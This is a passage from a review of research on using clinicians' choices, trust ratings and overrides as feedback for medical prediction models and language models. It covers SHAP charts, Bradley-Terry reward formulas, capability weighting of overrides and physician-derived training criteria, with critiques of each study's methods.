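The regression accounts for the pair of models but, as far as the paper reports, not for which clinician made each choice. Choices by the same person are rarely independent, so one or two clinicians who reacted strongly to large differences could have produced the slope, and another six clinicians might not have shown it. Vallon and colleagues found similar results when they changed the form of the regression, but those checks don't address the dependence between answers.

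A more cautious analysis would estimate a slope for each clinician and count how many are positive. If all six were positive, the p-value would be $2 \times (1/2)^6 \approx 0.031$, which happens to match the published one. With only six clinicians, a single negative slope would raise the p-value to 0.22.

The researchers acknowledge that having one rater per patient limits what they can learn about how much answers vary. When a clinician picks the unconstrained model for a patient, the constrained model's chart is probably wrong in some way if five colleagues would agree, but the choice is mostly noise if they would split about evenly. Developers need to tell these cases apart to learn from such choices, and showing all six clinicians the same 36 patients would have let the researchers estimate the variation.

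The study also did not train a reward model on the choices, use one to improve a prediction model, or measure clinical decisions. Such a reward model would have started with 113 votes for the unconstrained version and 103 for the constrained one.

A developer might avoid this problem by asking only about patients for whom two models differ greatly, since the SHAP distance can be calculated without knowing which model is better. In the illustration above, clinicians choose the constrained model more than half the time once the distance exceeds about 5.4. But the slope compares patients within a single pair of models, so the experiment doesn't provide a cut-off that would work for other models.

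### Willingness to use a model

An older study found a clearer preference for models that respect monotonicity. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) ran a rule-learning system with and without monotonicity constraints on two datasets, one about screening for dementia and the other about the risk of intellectual disability. They showed the rules to experts and asked how willing the experts would be to use them in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the constrained rules, which were also at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones.

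The difference from the prostate cancer result may come from the form of the display. A rule gives the direction of a relationship in words, whereas a SHAP chart for one patient does not. If an unconstrained system learned from a few odd patients that recalling more words on a memory test is a sign of dementia, an expert could see the mistake by reading the rule.

The experts were also asked a different question, whether they would use a rule. They can answer this by checking the rule against what they already believe, and a constrained rule will usually pass that check. Pazzani and colleagues conclude that consistency with existing medical knowledge makes learned models credible to experts. This would be true even if that knowledge were wrong, so experts' willingness to use a rule can show that a constraint removes an obstacle to adoption, but not that it improves the model.

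Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap*, asked 14 health professionals in Bangladesh to compare three displays from a model that predicts risk in pregnancy. For each of three patients, the displays showed a risk score alone, SHAP values, or SHAP values combined with the patient's measurements and a set of rules. The rules came from obstetric guidelines and used fuzzy logic, in which a patient's blood pressure can be partly normal and partly elevated. Participants preferred the combined display in 30 of 42 choices. The preference was weakest for the high-risk patient, for whom eight chose the combined display and six chose SHAP values alone.

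The combined display contained more information, so we can't tell from the result whether participants valued the rules or simply wanted more information. They also had little reason to be impressed by the model. The rules' risk score had a correlation of only 0.30 with patients' actual risk level, and the model's most influential feature was a measure of regional access to healthcare that the researchers had synthesised and added to an existing dataset. Participants still said in 55% of their answers that they would trust the explanations in practice, and answered "maybe" in another 31%.

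Physicians can also dislike an explanation they understand. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports a usability study of a system that helps set mechanical ventilators. Physicians correctly answered a question about a rule-based display, then unanimously recommended removing it. The rules only approximated the model, and the physicians feared that the display would make the model look simpler than it was, teach inexperienced users unproven rules and give a false sense of security.

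These physicians objected to the explanation but not to the advice itself. Someone told only that they had rejected the display might conclude that they disliked the model. The prostate cancer experiment has the same ambiguity, because a clinician who chose one chart over another might have been judging the model's behaviour or how convincing the chart looked.

### Trust and understanding

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested a display much like the one in the prostate cancer experiment. Their tool, CORONET, advises whether to admit a patient who has cancer and COVID-19. It gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends admission for scores above 1. In an online study, 23 doctors, nurses and other professionals decided whether to admit ten invented patients. For five patients, they saw only the score and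 recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a bar chart of SHAP values and a scatter plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes.

Before the test, 87% of participants wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation, and afterwards 78% said the bar chart was easy to interpret. But the explanations produced no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding. After the test, 57% rated their understanding of why the tool made wrong recommendations the same as before, and 17% rated it lower.

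Although the average did not change, participants' views shifted in both directions. With the explanation, 22% felt more reassured by the tool and 35% felt less reassured. It was rated more helpful for making safe decisions by 26% and less helpful by another 26%. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that an explanation can add to a clinician's doubts if it differs from their own assessment of the patient. If so, some participants may have been right to feel less reassured, and a developer who tried to maximise trust would be working against doubts that may be justified.

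Explanations can also change what clinicians believe about a patient without changing how much they trust the model. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) studied a model that predicts coagulopathy, a disorder in which blood doesn't clot properly, in badly injured patients. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Its explanation lists the facts that support or contradict the prediction, then the intermediate conditions, such as poor oxygen supply to the tissues, through which those facts affect the prediction.

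Sixteen clinicians assessed ten real cases, first alone and then with the model's prediction. In half the cases, they also received the explanation. The explanation made no significant difference to their trust in the prediction (p = 0.82), and they planned the same next steps as before. However, for patients who had coagulopathy, they rated it as more likely when they saw the explanation than when they saw only the prediction (p = 0.048).

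The study can't establish that this was a gain in accuracy, because the researchers selected only cases that the model got right. Anything that moved clinicians towards the model's prediction would have improved their answers. The result for patients without coagulopathy is also unclear. The researchers tested whether the explanation lowered clinicians' estimates for these patients and obtained a p-value of 0.98. If the test was one-sided, which the paper doesn't specify, this value suggests that the explanation raised those estimates too. It would then have made clinicians more worried in general, rather than better at identifying which patients had coagulopathy.

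Kyrimi and colleagues give two plausible reasons for the lack of effect on decisions. The clinicians were very experienced, and the standard steps for a trauma patient are much the same whatever a model predicts, so clinicians have little choice that an explanation could influence.

### Decisions after wrong advice

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), the largest of these experiments, measured decisions directly. In it, 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician completed 17 scenarios, of which five had no advice, eight had a good recommendation and four had a bad one. The researchers wrote the recommendations but presented them as the output of machine-learning models.

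Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had one of three kinds:

- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation
- relevant prescribing rules from two experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia

To score the choices, five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1). Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it, although they would have scored 0.667 by always following the recommendation. The table shows how the scores varied with the quality of the advice and the explanation. The last column gives clinicians' average rating, out of 5, of how useful the bad advice was.

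| Explanation | Score with good advice | Score with bad advice | Usefulness rating of bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.38 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.36 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.48 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.36 |

Bad advice lowered clinicians' scores overall. Among the four kinds of explanation, only the list of features produced a score (0.262) significantly below the 0.357 that clinicians achieved without advice. But that score did not differ significantly from the 0.298 they achieved when bad advice came with no explanation, so the result doesn't show that the features made bad advice more harmful. There was also no sign that the features helped clinicians notice that the advice was wrong.

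The clinicians had enough information to notice the bad recommendations. In one scenario, the model recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, a condition for which guidelines prefer other drugs, and the patient's history was on the same page. A list of features can be accurate for the patient and still lead to a poor choice, so a clinician who checks only that the features are relevant won't find the error.

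Clinicians' usefulness ratings did not reflect whether they followed the advice. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the advice as more useful. A developer who collected only the ratings would misjudge which clinicians relied on the system.

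The scores warrant some caution. The average of 0.357 is surprisingly low for a group made up mostly of psychiatrists, since a clinician who always picked a fair option would have scored 0.5. Some participants, recruited through social media and paid with a gift card, may have hurried. Others may have had defensible reasons to disagree with the five specialists.

Wysocki and colleagues also planted errors in their study, and their results were more encouraging for explanations. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it wrongly recommended sending home two patients who needed admission because of their cancer treatment. The tool explained its recommendation for only one of these patients, and 52% of participants overruled it in that case, compared with 35% in the other.

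The researchers see over-reliance in both figures. The second is better, but perhaps not because of the explanation. The two patients had different problems, and one may have been easier to recognise. Everyone also saw the patients in the same order, with the explained ones last, so participants had had more practice by then. With 23 participants, the difference amounts to four more correct decisions. The study could have avoided most of these problems by giving half of the participants the explanation for one patient and half for the other, as Kyrimi and colleagues did with their two sets of cases.

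When participants agreed with a recommendation, they also decided faster if it came with an explanation, taking a median of 38 seconds instead of 48. When they disagreed, they took longer with an explanation, 84 seconds instead of 61, though that difference could be due to chance. Wysocki and colleagues think the charts may have reassured people who already agreed, which would be a form of confirmation bias. They take the slower disagreement as evidence that explanations can also make people rely less on the tool. Practice could account for some of the faster agreement, but not the slower disagreement.

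### What a SHAP chart leaves out

Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP charts might not fully show how their two models differ. The charts have several gaps that are relevant to the experiment's result.

One is that each chart shows only the five features with the largest bars, whereas the SHAP distance covers every feature. If eighteen features outside the charts each differ by 0.1, they add 1.8 to the distance without changing the slide. That is more than the typical variation in distance between patients within a pair. The regression therefore relates clinicians' choices to a distance they could only partly see.

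Cancer stage may rarely have appeared in the charts, although clinicians have especially firm views about it. Most of the men were in stage group 2, which was also the average, so the bar for stage would usually have been close to zero and unlikely to reach the top five. A model could handle stages 3 and 4 absurdly, and the charts for most men would not show it.

When a feature does appear, the clinician needs to know its average to interpret its bar. The average PSA among these prostate cancer patients was 9.9, so a model that behaves perfectly may give a man with a PSA of 7 a positive bar. A clinician might expect that PSA to lower his predicted survival, because doctors often investigate a level above 4 in a healthy man, and would reject the right model if they judged the bar by its direction alone.

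A chart also can't show a feature that the model lacks. The two patients whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home needed admission for reasons outside the model's inputs, so the recommendation would have been dangerous even if every bar in the chart had been accurate and sensible. Wysocki and colleagues found that participants often overlooked this limitation despite seeing the explanation.

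The most basic gap is that a bar chart shows a patient at only one stage, so it can't show whether the model treats stage 4 as less serious than stage 3. An individual conditional expectation plot can, because it draws the model's prediction for one patient as a single feature takes each of its possible values. If predicted survival rose at a later stage, the line would turn upwards. Wysocki and colleagues considered this kind of plot for CORONET but chose bars after designers and oncologists discussed which layout was most intuitive. Bars may well be easier to use when deciding about one patient, but they don't show how the prediction changes with stage, which someone judging the model's behaviour needs to see.

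Curves would make the clinicians' task easier, but clinicians may not be needed if they use the curves only to find lines that slope the wrong way. A computer can do that once it has the nine expected directions, which a short survey already supplied. Comparing models is worth a clinician's time only if it brings out judgements that such a survey misses. For example, a clinician might find a drop of two percentage points between stages 2 and 4 too small, or object to a model that treats a low PSA as reassuring in a man with very abnormal cancer cells.

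An experiment could test for this by using pairs of models that both obey all nine constraints but differ in other ways. Several clinicians would judge each patient, half of them seeing bars and half curves. If those who saw curves agreed with one another much more often than chance, their choices would contain information about the models that the constraints don't. If they didn't agree, a reward model trained on their choices would learn little beyond what the survey had already established.

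## Clinicians' responses to recommendations as training data

Clinicians also make choices outside experiments. When hospital software recommends a drug or a test, a clinician accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, and the software records the response. Some developers want to train models on these records, which are far more plentiful than the 216 choices between charts, but they first need a way to turn the responses into a reward.

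### How choices become a reward

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that people tend to choose the option with the higher one. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, give the form that most reward models use:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A} + e^{\beta r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

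$\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. At zero, they are equally likely to pick either option, and at very high values they almost always pick the one with the higher reward. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the loss, which is the sum of $-\log P$ over the choices the person made.

Suppose a reward model gives treatment A a reward of 1.2 and treatment B a reward of 0.4, with $\beta = 1$. It predicts a 69% probability that a clinician will choose A. The table shows the effect of one training step with a step size of 0.5 after each possible choice.

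| Clinician chooses | Predicted probability | Loss | New rewards for A and B | New probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 0.37 | 1.36 and 0.24 | 75% |
| B | 31% | 1.17 | 0.86 and 0.74 | 53% |

The unexpected choice changes the rewards more than twice as much as the expected one. In practice, a reward model calculates the rewards from facts about the patient and the treatment, so each choice also changes the rewards for similar patients.

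A predicted probability of 69% that a clinician chooses treatment A over B could describe two different situations. Each clinician might choose A 69% of the time, or 69% of clinicians might always choose A and the rest always choose B. With one shared reward and one value of $\beta$, the formula cannot distinguish these situations.

Medical researchers trained scores on comparisons before the technique became well known through language models. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, noted that experts struggle to put a number on how ill a patient is but can often say which of two patients is worse. Their method learns a severity score that ranks such pairs correctly and changes smoothly over time. They also wanted to avoid the problem behind the asthma pattern, in which successful treatment makes dangerous conditions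 look safe. Comparisons help because a judgement about who is more ill now doesn't depend on who later survives.

For their own sepsis score, however, Dyagilev and Saria generated the pairs from a clinical guideline. Other researchers have used different substitutes for clinicians' comparisons. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes these comparisons as costly and hard to collect at scale, and learns from clinical notes instead. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a sepsis simulator in which the researchers already know the true reward. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) ranks periods of treatment by patients' outcomes, so treatment influences the rankings, which Dyagilev and Saria were trying to avoid.

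### Recommending drugs for tuberculosis

In *A treatment recommender clinical decision support system for personalized medicine*, Verboven, Calders and colleagues (2022) collected judgements from clinicians over several rounds. Their system recommends treatment for tuberculosis that is resistant to rifampicin, one of the main tuberculosis drugs. Each regimen combines four of 24 drugs, so a patient who could take any of the 24 would have 10,626 possible regimens.

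The researchers' prototype scored each regimen from 0 to 1 on 18 features, such as toxicity, cost and the ability to kill bacteria, and added up the scores. Six clinicians then reviewed regimens for 355 South African patients, who had 129 different patterns of drug resistance among them. For each review, the software picked one of the patient's three top-ranked regimens at random. A regimen that already had $f$ reviews lost its place in the top three with a probability of

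$$1 - 0.2^{f},$$

which is 80% after one review and 96% after two. The next regimen on the list then took its place. This spread the reviews over more regimens but still gave some a second opinion, so that no single clinician could veto a regimen.

The clinicians said whether they would prescribe the regimen. If not, they explained why and named the one they would prescribe instead. The researchers trained a random forest on these answers to predict, from a regimen's features, how likely clinicians were to approve it. They ranked each patient's regimens by this probability, leaving out the feedback about that patient, and used the new rankings to choose regimens for the next round of reviews.

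| | Regimens shown | Observations | Clinicians | Top regimen acceptable | Mean average precision | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 479 | 855 | 5 | 89% | 53% | 90% |
| Round 2 | 445 | 719 | 6 | 95% | 69% | 97% |
| Round 3 | 360 | 607 | 6 | 95% | 72% | 95% |
| New province | 375 | 592 | 5 | 78% | 68% | 87% |

The observations include the alternatives clinicians proposed. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first acceptable regimen is at the top of a patient's list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Mean average precision rises when all the acceptable regimens move up the list.

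Feedback improved the rankings between rounds, both through the random forest and through changes the researchers made to the features after reading the clinicians' comments. For example, they replaced one measure of a drug's effectiveness with three. They stopped after round 3 because the scores had levelled off.

The final test used patients from another province with 64 resistance patterns absent from training. The share of patients whose top regimen was acceptable fell to 78%, which Verboven and colleagues interpret as substantial overfitting. They suggest that the clinicians had less experience with these rarer patterns, and that removing two unlicensed drugs from the options may have disrupted relationships the model had learned. They attribute the 89% in round 1 to the prototype but don't report how the prototype performed in the new province, so the feedback may have made recommendations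 there better or worse.

The study comes close to a complete feedback loop outside language models. The system proposed regimens, clinicians judged them, and a random forest, serving as the reward model, learned to predict their judgements. Its predictions determined what the clinicians saw next. Optimising against the random forest was easy because a computer can score every possible regimen and pick the best.

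The method differs from feedback-driven alignment, as Vallon and colleagues describe it, in two ways. The random forest learned from separate yes-or-no answers, even though each rejected regimen and its proposed replacement already formed a comparison. The clinicians also judged treatments, so their feedback didn't correct a model's predictions of survival or any other outcome. Verboven and colleagues measured success by the clinicians' approval, so these results don't show whether the recommended regimens cure more patients. They planned a clinical trial as the last stage of development.

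### Models retrained in hospitals

Hospitals have retrained models already in use on clinicians' feedback, but that feedback has been corrected labels or responses to alerts. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that looks for bleeding in brain scans. During a three-month trial at two Oslo sites in 2024, radiologists corrected the model's errors on screen, and the researchers retrained it with 40 of the corrected scans.

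On scans from the three-month trial, the retrained version caught 90.3% of the 154 bleeds and the previous version caught 83.1%, a difference of 11 bleeds. But the hospitals confirmed the same number of bleeds, 154, during the trial, and the 40 corrected scans also came from that period, so the researchers may have tested the new version partly on scans it had learned from. In a separate set kept out of training, it found all 70 bleeds, one more than the previous version, but raised six more false alarms among 150 scans without bleeding.

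*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on clinicians' responses to reminders about the shingles vaccine at a New York hospital system. Every day, the model learned from the latest responses and hid reminders that a clinician seemed unlikely to act on. The researchers turned it on every other week for six weeks. It hid about 44% of reminders, and doctors ordered an average of 326 vaccinations a week with the model on and 331 with it off. The difference could be due to chance, but with only three weeks in each condition, the study can't rule out a drop of 10%.

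This model predicts what the clinician will do, not whether the patient would benefit. The clinician's own history influenced its predictions most, so a doctor who ignored reminders would see fewer of them, including some her patients might have needed. The researchers could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden reminders. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that systems of this kind may perpetuate poor decisions. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, such systems have shown feasibility only in single-site studies.

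### Five reasons for an override

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of such responses. They treat an override as a preference for what the clinician did instead. They work for Altitude, whose system gives recommendations to clinicians who manage chronic diseases. They consider a modified recommendation more informative than a rejected one. A doctor who halves the suggested dose has approved the drug and shown that the dose should be lower.

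They distinguish five reasons for an override, each of which calls for a different response from the developer:

| Reason | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has stopped taking a medicine, but the chart doesn't mention it | The information about patients |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The reward model |
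| Workflow | The doctor agrees but has no time to discuss the treatment at this visit | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The information about the organisation |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug and refers the patient elsewhere | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

Clinicians don't usually label their overrides this way, so a classifier has to infer the reason from the action they took instead, their past overrides, their colleagues' behaviour and any explanation they gave. Only overrides of the second kind are direct evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

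To allow for inexperience, Singh and colleagues replace the fixed $\beta$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$\beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is a clinician's capability in one area of medicine, from 0 to 1. They also multiply each response's contribution to the training objective by $\beta(\kappa)$, so responses from more capable clinicians count for more.

As far as they know, this separation of competence from preference is new to reward learning. But Daniels-Koch and Freedman had already let $\beta$ depend on both the person and the question in 2022. In their simulations with four artificial teachers, a learner that always queried the best-qualified teacher scored 890 on a walking task, compared with 259 for one that chose teachers at random. The learner was given each teacher's expertise in advance, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would be impossible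 with real people.

### When 35 of 50 clinicians decline a sound drug

The main example in *Learning from Disagreement* concerns SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. Guidelines recommend them, but 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start one because they lack experience with it. Suppose that they refer the patient to a cardiologist instead and that the other 15 accept the recommendation. If every response counts equally, the best-fitting difference in reward between the drug and referral is

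$$\log\frac{15}{35} \approx -0.85.$$

The system would then stop recommending a drug that works. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

Whether the capability weight prevents it depends on $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, but the paper doesn't give their values. The table assumes a capability of 0.2 for the 35 clinicians, as in the paper's illustration, and 0.9 for the other 15. Each response counts $\beta(\kappa)$ times.

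| | Weight of each refusal | Weight of each acceptance | Weighted share for the drug | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capability weight | 1 | 1 | 30% | −0.85 |
| $\beta_0 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 0.5$ | 1.10 | 1.45 | 36% | −0.57 |
| $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ | 0.30 | 1.00 | 59% | +0.36 |

The same 50 responses can thus count for or against the drug, depending on two numbers that the designer chooses.

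The system also has to estimate each clinician's capability, which Singh and colleagues propose learning together with the reward. Training alternates between two steps. The first keeps the rewards fixed and assigns high capability to clinicians whose behaviour the reward model predicts well. The second keeps the capabilities fixed and updates the rewards, using the new capability estimates as weights.

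This procedure could make the error in the example worse. During a system's first weeks, Singh and colleagues would weight all overrides equally, so the first learned reward could favour referral. The 35 clinicians who refer their patients would then match the reward model's predictions and get a high capability estimate, while the 15 who accept the drug would get a lower one. The next update would give the refusals more weight.

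Singh and colleagues recognise that the two models could reinforce each other's errors. They would start with rough estimates of capability from credentials and experience, then check the trained reward model against patients' outcomes. If the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes, they would discard it and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable. In the example, the clinicians' responses can't supply the correct answer, so it has to come from those assumptions or from the outcomes.

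The formula also can't reproduce the paper's own illustration, in which early-career nurse practitioners decline the drug 80% of the time and experienced doctors decline it 15% of the time. A low $\beta$ represents someone who chooses almost at random, but inexperienced clinicians avoid the drug consistently. If the drug has the higher reward, the formula puts the chance of acceptance above 50% for any positive $\beta$.

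A separate term for reluctance, $h$, would fix this:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta\,\Delta r - h)}}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the drug's advantage in reward. With $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta r = 1.7$, a clinician with no reluctance accepts 85% of the time, and one with a reluctance of 3.1 accepts 20% of the time. But a group's refusals look the same whether its members are reluctant or think the drug is worse. To separate these explanations, the developer must assume that some other group's choices reflect only the drug's merits.

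### What override records contain

Override records have advantages over choices made for a study. The decisions affect actual patients whom the clinicians know, and the record may later show what happened to those patients. In an illustrative estimate by Singh and colleagues, a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, and fifty such clinicians would produce at least 500,000 responses in six months.

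That volume could also make the responses less informative. Clinicians who see too many alerts start to dismiss them without much thought, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received about 100 reminders and drug alerts a week. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If extra reminders caused the whole difference, one more per visit would lower an acceptance rate from 20% to 14%. A reward model that wasn't given the number of reminders would then lower the reward for the recommended care by 0.43, even though the patients and the treatment were the same.

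Most of what researchers know about overrides comes from medication alerts, which warn about allergies, interactions or doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate varied most for drug interaction alerts, from 0% to 95%. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, one of the studies in the review, 68.2% of 496 overridden interaction alerts were appropriate, even though the researchers had sampled only the clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

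A high override rate may show that the alerts are poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 7.3% of the alerts in one system were clinically appropriate. It also suggests that frequent irrelevant alerts led physicians to override some good ones out of habit. A model trained on such records would correctly learn that most alerts are useless, but it might also learn to hide the few that matter.

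The record often doesn't show why a clinician objected. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of alerts, and 37.7% had no documented reason. Even a stated reason can be ambiguous. "Will monitor", one of the most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, might describe a careful plan or might only be the quickest way to dismiss the alert.

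Payment can affect overrides too. A clinic paid for each visit earns revenue from a referral and bears no cost when treatment starts late. Singh and colleagues include the payment contract among the reward model's inputs, so the same treatment can have different rewards under different contracts. They expect payment to influence which skills doctors develop and which services a clinic builds, rather than to make doctors change their decisions according to each patient's insurance. If so, developers would have to compare several organisations to measure the effect of payment, because the contract hardly varies within a single organisation. Thresholds inferred from prescriptions have a similar weakness.

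Patients' outcomes can't settle these questions without further analysis. The doctor who declines a drug because of high potassium may be treating an unusually sick patient, so a later hospital admission doesn't show that she was wrong to decline. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs statistical techniques for estimating treatment effects from observational data, but don't develop these. They say validation of the framework's predictions is under way, but the paper reports no results from it.

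### Discounting dissent

A capability weight gives a developer a way to dismiss criticism. A company that sells recommendations benefits if refusals look like inexperience, and the proposed training makes this easy because the system rates clinicians as capable when its own reward model predicts what they do. A doctor who often disagrees for a reason that isn't in the data will seem less capable and lose influence. Singh and colleagues write that, once the reward model is accurate, any overrides it can't explain are by definition due to other factors, primarily capability. An override made for a good reason missing from the patient's record would fall into that group, even though they have a separate category for context.

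They do warn that the clinicians with the highest weights may share a bias, which the weighting would amplify. They also warn that clinicians can't respond to a recommendation the system has stopped showing, so their responses can't restore it, as with the hidden shingles reminders. They suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the system ranks low and comparing the system's advice with guidelines.

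Some weighting by reliability is still reasonable, because treating everyone as equally reliable is also an assumption. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating people's reliability is particularly harmful when a system learns from them. However, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, questions to a less reliable teacher reveal more. Someone who always picks the better option shows only which option is better, whereas someone who picks it 60% of the time for one pair and 90% for another also shows that the gap between the options is larger in the second pair.

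Job titles are a poor substitute for measuring capability. In the paper's illustration, nurse practitioners decline the heart drug more often than experienced doctors. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, though both groups accepted fewer than 1%. The nurse practitioners may have been more careful, or they may have deferred to the computer more readily. Weighting responses by credentials would discount their acceptances without establishing which explanation was right.

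A developer could answer much of the objection by measuring clinicians' capability before looking at their overrides, for example by counting how many patients each clinician has started on the drug or by testing clinicians on cases with agreed answers. A clinician's acceptances should get the same weight as their overrides, so that uncritical approval doesn't count as strong support. The developer should also publish the unweighted result. If the drug is favoured only under certain values of $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, readers can then see that the conclusion depends on the developer's choice of those values.

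A developer could also run an experiment to test why the 35 clinicians refused. Singh and colleagues want to give inexperienced clinicians checklists of safety limits, doses and follow-up tests alongside the recommendation. The developer could offer these checklists to half of the 35 at random. If inexperience was the main obstacle, the clinicians with checklists should start the drug more often, and their patients should do at least as well as the other clinicians' patients. If they kept declining, the developer would have to seriously consider that they might disagree with the recommendation.

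## Medical language models: does clinician preference track safety?

Clinicians can compare two written answers more easily than two charts of SHAP values. Developers of medical language models have therefore collected many more clinician judgements and used them in training. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used more than 12,500 evaluations by 241 clinicians to align and assess one model. Collections this large let researchers check whether clinicians prefer the safer answer.

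### Turning choices into written criteria

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the preferences of 111 physicians. They took 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers, from public collections of users' votes. For each question, three physicians chose the answer they thought was better. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions, so any two of them agreed on about 70% on average. The physicians agreed with the original users on 60% to 64% of the questions.

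The method turns these choices into a reward in four steps:

1. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model, reads the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice. It drafts 7 to 20 criteria that a good answer should meet.
2. One physician suggests corrections and a second checks them, for up to three rounds.
3. During training, the model writes eight answers to each question. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, acts as a judge and scores each answer against the criteria.
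4. The training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward model, the judge does not learn from the choices directly, and they affect training only through the criteria. The physicians' work took 632 hours, or a little over five minutes per question. If that total covers the three choices as well as the corrections and checks, each task took only about a minute.

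The researchers and physicians condensed recurring criteria into 119 principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. Under one principle, a response to a possible emergency should describe the possible danger calmly, then give next steps in order. GPT-5.1 selects the principles that fit a new question and turns them into criteria. This added 16,872 questions to the training data without physicians having to review the criteria for each one.

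The table shows how a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored after training on each kind of criteria. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own scoring criteria, and "Hard" is a difficult subset. The safety score comes from another benchmark, LLMEval-Med.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
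| Drafts by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Principles, with the added questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

A larger model's score on the Hard subset rose from 15.0 to 33.4, above OpenAI's o3 (31.6) but slightly below the specialised medical model Baichuan-M2 (34.7).

Most of the small model's gain came from the unrevised drafts. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points on the Hard subset and 4.1 overall, but the safety score fell by 3.6. This fall does not support the claim by Lyu and colleagues that physicians' supervision makes safety-critical behaviour more consistent. They report no confidence intervals for these scores, so the smaller differences may be noise.

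The drafts already reflected the physicians' views to some extent, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer they preferred. Training another model on criteria drafted from the original users' votes could have shown how much that information helped. HealthBench also resembles the training, since both use a language model to check answers against written criteria and reward those that meet them. A higher score therefore shows that a model has become better at meeting such criteria, but not that clinicians would find its answers safer.

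### A popular model with more failures

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' preferences with their safety ratings. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries judged answers from 13 language models on MOOVE, an online platform. They made 26,804 choices between pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A negative rating counts as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or endanger someone.

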